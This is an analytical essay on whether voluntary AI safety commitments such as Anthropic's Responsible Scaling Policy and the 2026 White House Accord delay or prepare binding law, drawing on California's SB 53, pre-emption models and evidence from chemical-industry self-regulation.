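The more serious complaint is that Anthropic's staff described the policy as firmer than it was. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would hold them to their commitments even if they were later tempted to break them. Some also told him that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from government-backed hackers. In 2023 Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. According to Zvi, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and the market's estimate had fallen to about 0% by April 2026.

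The written policy was ambiguous. It said in bold type that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, but the company could revise the policy. Later versions said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Hubinger maintains that he only said the conditions were clear, and never that they could not change. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

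Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, believed that Anthropic and its staff had used the stronger version to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict rules. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that it had also helped attract investors.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. He agreed that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved. He thought the RSP had played some part in recruitment, though less than the earlier talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He rejected the charge about regulation. Like Hubinger and Christiano, he had seen RSPs as a route to strict rules, and he thought it partly a success that companies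 had discovered the problems with precise thresholds before any law required them. He would not comment on fundraising.

Thomas had little reason to invent a fault in his own conduct, so his concession is good evidence that the claims shifted. It is harder to tell what difference those claims made. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific accounts he had seen of who promised what, and of who made important plans because of it. Ruben Bloom, who has helped to run LessWrong, gives a partial account. He says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier, and offered this as a reason to worry less. By his account, the RSP became the new reason after Anthropic abandoned that position.

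Calling an RSP insufficient doesn't solve this problem, because someone can think a promise is too small and still believe it is binding. A better remedy is to rely only on the written text, and to ask the company to write down anything its staff say beyond it. But this may produce weaker texts. The two speakers in the 2023 dialogue noted that a company can be frank in a document that only describes its plans, but has a reason to promise little and postpone the hardest questions when the document is binding. The more optimistic speaker suggested marking which parts of a policy were firm and which were best guesses. After the 2026 revision, Thomas suggested that Anthropic was "committed to" its new measures under the current policy. Zvi thought the right word was "intending", since outsiders would then at least know what they were being asked to endorse.

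### Diversion

One version of the diversion argument is Habryka's estimate that most of the AI safety community's talent and funding went into conditional commitments. Another is that these commitments affect which policies people are willing to discuss. METR presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and Leahy and Alfour report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the RSP to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Once RSPs are established as the middle ground, anyone who asks for stronger measures has to show that they are not being unreasonable.

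One reader of *We're Not Ready* objected to its assumption that the middle ground is good. If someone wants to kill you, the reader wrote, you do not negotiate over how many limbs they may take. Amodei had put the chance of a disaster on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and to this reader a compromise with his company seemed closer to that negotiation than to an ordinary political bargain. The reader did not oppose partial improvements as such, but denied that a responsible scaling policy was an improvement if people wrongly believed it was sufficient.

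Karnofsky answered that being a compromise was one point in a policy's favour but did not settle the matter. That is fair. The limbs comparison also leaves out that refusing to bargain does not stop a company from building AI, and a person with no means of escape might well negotiate. The objection is much stronger against people who could win more by holding out.

Supporters also dispute how much effort the commitments absorbed. One replied that only a handful of people were working out the details of conditional pauses in 2023, and that most of them would otherwise have done something short of campaigning for an immediate pause. Another commenter wrote in 2026 that METR and Apollo, which also evaluates models, had moved away at least a year earlier from the strategy Habryka described.

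The sceptic in the 2023 dialogue feared a slower diversion, in which the careers and reputations of people working on AI safety would come to depend on good relations with AI companies. By the sceptic's count, the companies already employed most of these people, and more would join them. By the time a policy turned out to be empty, few people whose opinion mattered would be free to object. The other speaker suggested that outsiders could withhold full endorsement until Anthropic had defined ASL-4. The sceptic expected this to transfer influence to people who gave their endorsement without waiting. Both liked the idea of employees writing down in advance what would make them resign loudly, and perhaps sharing the list with like-minded colleagues, because it is easy to put off leaving when each disappointment is small.

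Publicly stating that RSPs are insufficient helps keep stronger policies under discussion, but it can't recover the time of someone who has spent three years designing thresholds. To make up for that lost time, funders have to keep paying people who work on binding law and have no ties to the companies.

### Does it matter whether anyone meant to mislead?

Critics often call these effects safety-washing, which means presenting an activity as safer or more responsible than it is. The word comes from greenwashing, which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined after noticing hotels that saved money on laundry by asking guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake.

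Some safety-washing is deliberate. A company might set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it no power over releases. But safety-washing can also be unintentional. A researcher at an AI company may sincerely choose questions and accept arguments that happen to suit the employer, or an independent researcher's honest work may end up in a company's publicity. Leahy and Alfour made a claim like the latter about Christiano, writing that others were using his RSPs to safety-wash scaling.

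A weak commitment misleads legislators just as much whether its backers are lying or mistaken, because legislators see a policy, a name and a list of supporters, but not anyone's motives. Meyer and Rowan's decoupled organisations also depend on sincere people, because good faith makes inspection seem unnecessary.

Motive affects what to do next. Someone who misled people by accident may correct the impression when a critic points it out, as Karnofsky and Thomas did to some extent, while someone who did it on purpose will probably find another way to mislead them. Motive also affects blame, and the accusation of "safety-washing" is easiest to abuse when it is used to assign blame. Anyone can measure a factory's emissions, but experts do not agree on what makes an AI system safe, so the term can become a name for any approach the speaker dislikes. A critic can avoid this by stating the false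 belief an audience is likely to form, such as that Anthropic will certainly stop if its safeguards are not ready.

### What would count as evidence?

The observations below could show whether each mechanism is at work. Researchers could test the effect of a name in a few weeks, but studying shifting claims would require emails and recruitment messages that companies may never release. None of these observations alone would prove that a law failed because of engagement, since legislators may have had other reasons not to act.

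| Mechanism | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Officials cite a researcher's approval as a reason to leave a rule out | Officials cite the same researcher's criticisms, or decide the same way whoever approves |
| Naming | People who read identical policies see less need for law when the title contains "responsible" | The title makes no difference to their answers |
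| Shifting claims | Messages from the time promise more than the policy did, especially to safety advocates | Staff told every audience that the company could revise the policy |
| Diversion | People turned down work on binding law to design commitments, and their organisations stopped proposing stricter measures | The same people would have done technical work anyway, and supporters of frameworks kept asking for strict law |

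## Do voluntary commitments delay binding rules or prepare the way for them?

Karnofsky and Christiano expected voluntary commitments to make good law easier to pass, while their critics expected the commitments to make such law seem unnecessary. Economists call the second effect pre-emption, where companies avoid a stricter rule by acting voluntarily. (Lawyers use the same word when a federal law overrides a state one.) The theory of pre-emption is older than the dispute about AI, and in some cases it supports a more favourable view of voluntary action than the critics hold.

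### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies can prevent a law by adopting voluntary restraints first. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby, and they will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the effort. Voluntary restraints can leave them with too little to gain.

Suppose a strict safety law would be worth 100 to the public and would cost the industry 60. Winning it would cost campaigners 30, and the industry would spend another 10 fighting them. If companies do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. But suppose companies first adopt voluntary measures that are worth 71 to the public and cost the industry 35. The law would then add only 29, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the campaigners don't pursue it.

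| | Public's net gain | Industry's cost |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no campaign | 0 | 0 |
| Campaigners win the strict law | 70 | 70 |
| Voluntary measures and no campaign | 71 | 35 |

Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. The public doesn't get the strict law, but it avoids the cost of campaigning for it, and both sides do better than they would have done by fighting. Companies deter campaigners by giving them most of what they want, whereas they normally keep rivals out of a market by threatening them.

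How much companies must offer to head off a law depends on how much it would cost to campaign for it. If campaigners value the law at 100 and could win it at a cost of 10, companies would have to offer voluntary measures worth just over 90. Critics who are ready to run a serious campaign can therefore improve a voluntary commitment without joining it, and people who negotiate its wording may get better terms as a result.

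The public does worse if campaigners speak for only some of the people who would benefit. Suppose half of the law's value goes to foreigners and future generations, whom the campaigners do not count. The law is then worth 50 to the campaigners, or 20 after subtracting the 30 it costs to win. Companies can satisfy them with measures they value at 21, which are worth 42 to everyone together, whereas a campaign would have brought everyone 70. This version is probably closer to reality, because an AI catastrophe could harm many people who have no vote where the leading companies are based.

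Mistakes about quality have a similar effect. If trusted researchers describe measures worth 40 as though they were worth 71, nobody campaigns and the public loses 30. This example illustrates the argument that engagement legitimises weak commitments. If a critic convinces people of the true figure, campaigning becomes worthwhile again.

Companies can also withdraw a promise more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. If the public loses interest and a new campaign would cost 60, companies can cut their measures from 71 to 41 without provoking one. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after the political will of 2023 had faded, although it gave competition as the reason.

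Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on data about toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a sign of how serious the threat of regulation was. They found that firms reduced their toxic releases when membership rose. This supports the claim that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it does not show that their restraint then stopped a law from passing.

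Egorov and Harstad (2017) added boycotts and the passage of time. In their model, allowing self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. If no regulator is willing to act, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and harms the companies. If a regulator is willing to act, companies regulate themselves to avoid its intervention, and they gain at the activists' expense. If AI resembles this model, voluntary commitments are most useful in Karnofsky's scenario of weak political support for strict rules, and may do harm in his scenario of strong support.

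### Promises between rivals

Both models are about a contest between companies and the people who want to regulate them. Companies also compete with one another, and Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled how promises affect that competition in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

Two companies are trying to dominate a market. At each step, a company can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. The first to finish wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

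Take a prize of 100, and suppose that skipping precautions doubles a company's speed but brings a 60% chance of disaster. Han and colleagues measure winnings per step, so a prize won in half the time counts double. Leaving aside the small costs and income along the way, a company can expect to win:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes precautions** | 50 | 0 |
| **Skips them** | 80 | 40 |

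Each company does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, but if both race, each can expect 40 instead of the 50 it would expect if both were careful. When racing doubles a company's speed, this conflict arises if the chance of disaster is between 50% and about 83%. Above that range, caution spreads without any help. Below it, two companies that race do better than two careful ones, and Han and colleagues treat racing as the better outcome for society.

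They are therefore wary of rules that punish all risk-taking, because a regulator who can't tell how dangerous a new technology is may punish companies when speed would be beneficial. Instead, they propose punishing only companies that promise to be careful and then break their word. Before the race, each company can offer to commit to precautions, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A company that breaks the agreement is slowed down, either by its rival, which loses some of its own speed in doing so, or by an outside institution.

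Han and colleagues found that this arrangement produced much more safety than punishment alone in the range where there is a conflict, and left companies free to move quickly where the risk was low. But some companies in the model sign an agreement to exploit a careful rival, and the researchers concluded that a voluntary approach needs enforcement. They describe their binding commitments as closer to law than to an ordinary voluntary code.

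In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless company's winnings but hurts nobody else, which is the model's biggest weakness as a guide to frontier AI. With a 40% chance of disaster, two racing companies would each expect 60 in the example above, so racing would count as better for society than caution, which nobody would accept if the disaster were a pandemic. The model also has no legislature, so it leaves open whether promises make laws less likely. It does suggest that a first law could usefully punish companies that break the promises they have already made.

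### Experiments on the demand for law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes reduce demand for strict rules. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation.

The results for activists and officials are the most worrying for supporters of engagement, because the activists had more reason than most voters to look closely at what companies were offering, and officials can turn a change of opinion into a decision. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped the researchers with the study of activists.

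The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. Persuading every AI company to sign a commitment would remove the worry that a careful company will lose to a careless one, but it may also do the most to convince people that a law is unnecessary.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) found a similar effect in a different area of policy. Governments rarely regulate what their companies do in other countries, and the study used a Swiss national referendum to examine whether voluntary action by business reduced demand for such rules. In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported a proposal to make companies answerable for harm abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. In a vote that close, a voluntary initiative might affect the result by persuading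 only a few people.

Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announcements of corporate changes could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political views. People might see a company's action as a sign that the problem is serious enough for a law, or as proof that the private sector is dealing with it. The paper suggests that legislators could use companies' endorsements when making the case for a law.

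These findings may be compatible. The studies with more hopeful findings covered laws that would require practices companies had already adopted, whereas Malhotra and colleagues studied rules that went well beyond those practices. A voluntary commitment could therefore make it easier to pass a law with the same content and harder to pass a stricter one, in which case supporters and critics of engagement could both be partly right.

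Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on AI companies by October 2026. People may also react differently to AI commitments, since many have only recently begun to think about AI's most serious risks, and a company's commitment might be the first evidence they see that those risks are real.

These experiments all compare people's opinions with and without voluntary action by companies, so they don't isolate the effect of engagement by outsiders, which is what a researcher deciding whether to endorse a framework needs to know. An experiment on AI could show three groups the same commitment. The first would see only the commitment, the second would also read that independent safety researchers had welcomed it, and the third would read that the researchers had welcomed it and called for binding law as well. If the third group wanted strict rules as much as the first, clearly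 calling for binding law would be enough to remove much of the danger of endorsing a commitment.

Even a good survey experiment would miss some of what shapes opinion in real politics, because respondents don't hear opponents criticise a commitment or learn a year later that a company has broken it. American states and the European Union have been writing laws on the same subjects as the voluntary commitments, which provides a rougher but more realistic test.

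### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties.

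In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. That May, all three had promised in Seoul not to deploy models if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to state ones. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the bill asked companies to do what they had already committed to doing. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after legislators made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

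Signing a voluntary promise clearly did not commit a company to supporting a similar legal duty. There is less evidence that the promises helped defeat the bill. California's legislators passed it about three months after the Seoul summit, so the commitments had not satisfied them. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He could have raised both objections even if no company had published a framework.

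Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a more modest bill that Wiener had also written. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing their thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. SB 53 has no compulsory outside audit and no general ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

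The voluntary frameworks directly influenced this law. In its opening findings, the legislature noted that publishing a framework was already industry practice among major developers, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. California used existing practice to justify a rule, as Christiano had predicted.

SB 1047 also contributed to SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. People who had campaigned for the strict bill in 2024 created some of the pressure for the modest one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which probably made it harder for other companies to claim that no responsible business could accept it. The law followed a commitment, a failed campaign and a company's endorsement, and there is no way to test whether it would have passed if one of them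 had been missing.

### How much of the frameworks became law?

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The final law dropped the prohibition but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers.

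The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it helps companies meet duties that are binding under the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Like the companies' own frameworks, it asks them to define levels of risk and prepare safeguards for each.

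| Duty | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Companies promise to publish one | They must publish one and follow it | Signatories must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Stopping when risk is too high | Promised, at thresholds each company sets | Required only so far as the company's own framework requires it | Signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable |
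| Outside assessment | Companies explain what part outsiders play | They must disclose how they use outside assessors | Usually expected, with exceptions |
| Reporting serious incidents | No specific duty | To the state | To the AI Office |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The framework is the part that most clearly comes from voluntary practice. Governments added fines and incident reports, which companies had less reason to impose on themselves. Companies still decide much of the most important content, because SB 53 requires a developer to explain its thresholds but doesn't set them. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

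Hubinger had hoped that governments would impose demanding policies on the whole industry. California's law did require companies that had lagged behind to publish a framework, but a company with lax thresholds can still fully comply. Han and colleagues' model gives a better reason to value the law. The law penalises broken promises, so a company gains less by making one it doesn't intend to keep. However, the penalty also gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to promise little.

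Europe would have had an AI law without the frameworks, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first RSP. But the frameworks probably influenced the content of the AI Act's code of practice. In California, they may also have affected whether there was a law at all, because SB 53 is largely a requirement to have a framework and would have been hard to write if none existed.

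The evidence that frameworks displaced stricter rules is weaker but not negligible. California and New York both ended up with laws close to existing practice after their legislatures had passed stricter bills. Voluntary commitments could explain this if they made similar laws easier to pass and stricter ones harder. But it could also be explained by governors' fear of driving AI companies out of their states, or by heavy company lobbying against the most expensive duties. To blame the frameworks, a critic would need evidence that the governors or their advisers thought the bans unnecessary because companies already had their own policies.

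### The White House Accord

In the federal government, the most prominent development of 2026 was another voluntary promise. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, which describes four layers of control:

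- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, checks their alignment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessors.

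The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common testing method and that the government will not appoint the auditors. The arrangement gives an outside auditor a formal role in each company, but the company chooses the auditor.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investments for national security risks, examines the accord's wording. The committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator writes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should"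 because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet.

This criticism is mostly right, but another sentence in the accord is firmer. After calling the controls and audits critical to a safe future, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that appointed no outside evaluator would find it hard to claim it had kept this commitment, but one that appointed a friendly evaluator with little access could defend itself much more easily, because the accord does not define what makes an evaluator independent.

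The difference could matter in law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to lead policy on responsible AI at Google, identified a possible legal remedy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which may include publicly committing to something and not doing it. This would be a weak version of the enforcement in Han and colleagues' model, because someone would have to discover the breach, the commission would have to choose to act, and the company could dispute what a vaguely worded commitment required.

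Most of the published reactions were critical. Writing for the Brookings Institution in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argued that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall made a similar complaint and added that the text sets no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, noted that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of generative AI, summarised the companies' position as an agreement not to be regulated.

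At the Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, Londoño (2026) was more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI open. This view has some merit, because the accord combines an outside assessor with a board committee, and a company that later abandons either will have to explain why its competitors still have them. If the four layers become normal practice, a court may also expect them of a careful company, as Wildeford's argument about negligence suggests.

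Wheeler and Londoño disagree more about whether companies should fill in the accord's details than about what it contains. Someone who expects Congress to write poor rules will see letting companies experiment first as an advantage, while someone who expects companies to choose whatever costs them least will see it as the accord's main defect.

### Will the accord delay a law?

Malhotra and colleagues' experiments give some reason to worry. They found the strongest effects when a whole industry took part. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord that way, writing that the leaders of every major American AI lab had committed to the controls and that this "should give people more confidence" in the technology. Mehta thought the companies' biggest incentive to keep their word was that people are more willing to use technology they trust, at a time when polls show widespread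 scepticism about AI. That scepticism also creates demand for regulation. A reassuring accord would reduce that demand whether or not it made AI safer, though the reduction would be deserved if it did.

Some of the signatories had recently asked for more than the accord contains. About two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had called for slower development of new models until safeguards could catch up. According to Nautilus, he thought the most effective way to do this was to regulate every frontier AI company in the United States, with requirements for transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside the companies. The accord includes voluntary outside assessment but no legal duty, and Marcus noted that it doesn't mention slowing down. The companies do not appear to have traded a strict law for this modest promise, since there was no sign that the government had been offering them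 one. Amodei could consistently sign the accord and continue to ask for a strict law.

The signatories left the question open, writing that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mehta said that nobody was considering this in the near future. The statement does not commit anyone to supporting legislation, but advocates of a new law can quote it to the six companies.

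The closest precedent is the set of commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) reports that Ben Buchanan, who helped write that pledge, says the administration knew voluntary promises would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. The order came three months after the first companies signed, and it required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. So the 2023 pledge did not stop the government from acting. Buchanan's role in the pledge and his later consulting for Anthropic and other firms give him some reason to present it as a first step, but the order supports his account.

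Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the voluntary promises that had preceded its binding requirements remained. The beliefs of the people in power explain both the introduction and the removal of those requirements better than the promises do. If Congress passes nothing in the year after the 2026 accord, there will therefore be weaker grounds for blaming the accord, because a president who favours self-regulation would probably have opposed strict rules anyway.

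The accord could have more influence on people who have not yet made up their minds, including members of Congress and state legislators. If a legislator stopped supporting compulsory audits because six companies had promised to hire auditors, that would be good evidence that the accord had pre-empted binding rules. There would be evidence that it had prepared the way for them if a legislator copied its four layers into a bill. But if that bill let each company choose its own auditor and define its own controls, the accord would have helped both to produce a law and to keep it weak.

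## Did voluntary programmes in other industries change what companies did?

Other industries adopted voluntary programmes decades before AI companies did, and researchers have compared the later conduct of members with that of similar non-members. Programmes without inspections or penalties mostly did badly in these comparisons. Programmes with both have a better reputation, but their effects are harder to measure because almost every eligible company joined.

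### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In American polls, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care programme, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

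King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified practices rather than results. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but let each one decide by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

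King and Lenox described how such a programme could still work. Executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, staff might adopt new norms, and members might teach one another how to pollute less. Karnofsky later hoped RSPs would have some of the same effects. But companies might also join to improve their reputations and do little.

To find out which had happened, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type in the same year.

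The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the cuts came faster after Responsible Care began. But the speed-up came from non-members. Members improved no faster than before, and more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, which would mean it did some good in a way its founders didn't intend.

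The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that they did not improve faster. The first finding lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

### Why the worst polluters joined

King and Lenox also found that companies with high emissions for their size and type of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. This is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people its makers least want. Health insurance sold at a single price, for instance, is worth most to people who expect to be ill. Responsible Care gave every member the same badge, which was worth most to companies with reason to fear lawsuits, inspections and protests.

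A company with a poor record could protect itself by using its membership to show that it followed accepted practice, because outsiders could not easily tell what each member was doing. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen". Dirty companies may also have had a more innocent reason to join, since they had the most to learn. Wildeford hoped that common safety practices would have the opposite effect in AI and expose careless companies in court.

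Adverse selection is about which companies join. A company may also make less effort after joining because membership has reduced the pressure on it, which economists call moral hazard. The two are hard to separate in data. If members pollute more than non-members, the programme may have increased their pollution, or it may have attracted companies that would have polluted more anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations. They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and joining would make its Louisiana plant a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey should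 not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana. If plants that became members for such reasons still pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, adverse selection is a less likely explanation.

The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

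The estimate depends on the assumption that what Dow does in New Jersey has no direct effect in Louisiana, which would be false if engineers at one plant shared cleaner methods with the other. The researchers also lacked good figures for each plant's output, so they used its number of employees instead. In an earlier working paper covering 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution. The exact figure of 15.9% therefore deserves less confidence than the conclusion that the programme did not reduce pollution.

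The same two researchers found a much more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they matched members with non-members that looked similar, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even on that figure, they put the savings at $180 million a year.

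The difference may exist because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while routine pollution mostly harms neighbours. That would have given companies a selfish reason to apply what they learned about preventing accidents. If the same holds for AI, voluntary schemes should improve precautions that also protect the company, such as security against the theft of model weights, more than those that mainly protect everyone else.

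### Did outside certification help?

When Lenox presented new findings in 2002, the industry replied that the programme he had studied no longer existed. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme had outside verification. The reply was fair, and supporters of early AI frameworks have also made it.

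The association had another reason to change the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado report in a 2013 draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, that laws and regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. So the programme had not stopped lawmakers from acting, but members could no longer claim that it took them far beyond their legal duties. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member, with first audits due by the end of 2007.

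Two studies of the new rules found no clear effect on emissions or accidents. The published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants and other chemical plants, following 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

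Neither result proves that certification did nothing. The data end only a few years after the first audits, and serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement could go undetected. But the design of the audits makes a small effect plausible. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, and the company had to demonstrate progress, but the programme set no limit on pollution. Campos criticised RSPs for the same kind of omission, and an audit of an AI company might likewise confirm that it had followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was strict enough.

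The trade association's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (Montes de Oca, 2024) reports further environmental improvements and a better worker safety rate among members than in American manufacturing as a whole. These results may well be real, but the companies supplied the data themselves, and a comparison with all manufacturers cannot show whether members do better than other chemical companies.

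### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched its Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to respect human rights, labour standards and the environment, and added anti-corruption to these aims in 2004. To join, a company sends a letter from its chief executive supporting the Compact's principles. It must then report on its progress every year, but the UN does not verify the reports. For most of the 2000s, a company could go four years without submitting one before the UN removed it from the list of participants. The Compact's founders chose this design because they wanted companies with serious problems to join, learn from others and improve.

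*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) tested whether members improved, using data on 2,950 listed American companies from 2000 to 2010. An investment research firm had rated each company every year on a list of strengths and a list of concerns. A company could earn a strength cheaply, for example by adopting a human rights policy or a recycling programme, whether or not the policy or programme worked. Concerns cost much more to fix, and included hazardous waste, large emissions and major controversies over working conditions at suppliers. Earlier research had found that a company's ratings for environmental concerns tracked its actual pollution, but its ratings for environmental strengths did not.

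Berliner and Prakash compared changes in companies' ratings after they joined with changes in other companies' ratings over the same years. Members gained strengths, but their concerns also increased, by about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far companies' scores typically differ from the average). The increase was about 0.5 when they compared members only with companies of similar size and profits. Members also had more concerns before joining, which suggests that the Compact, like Responsible Care, attracted companies with reputations to repair.

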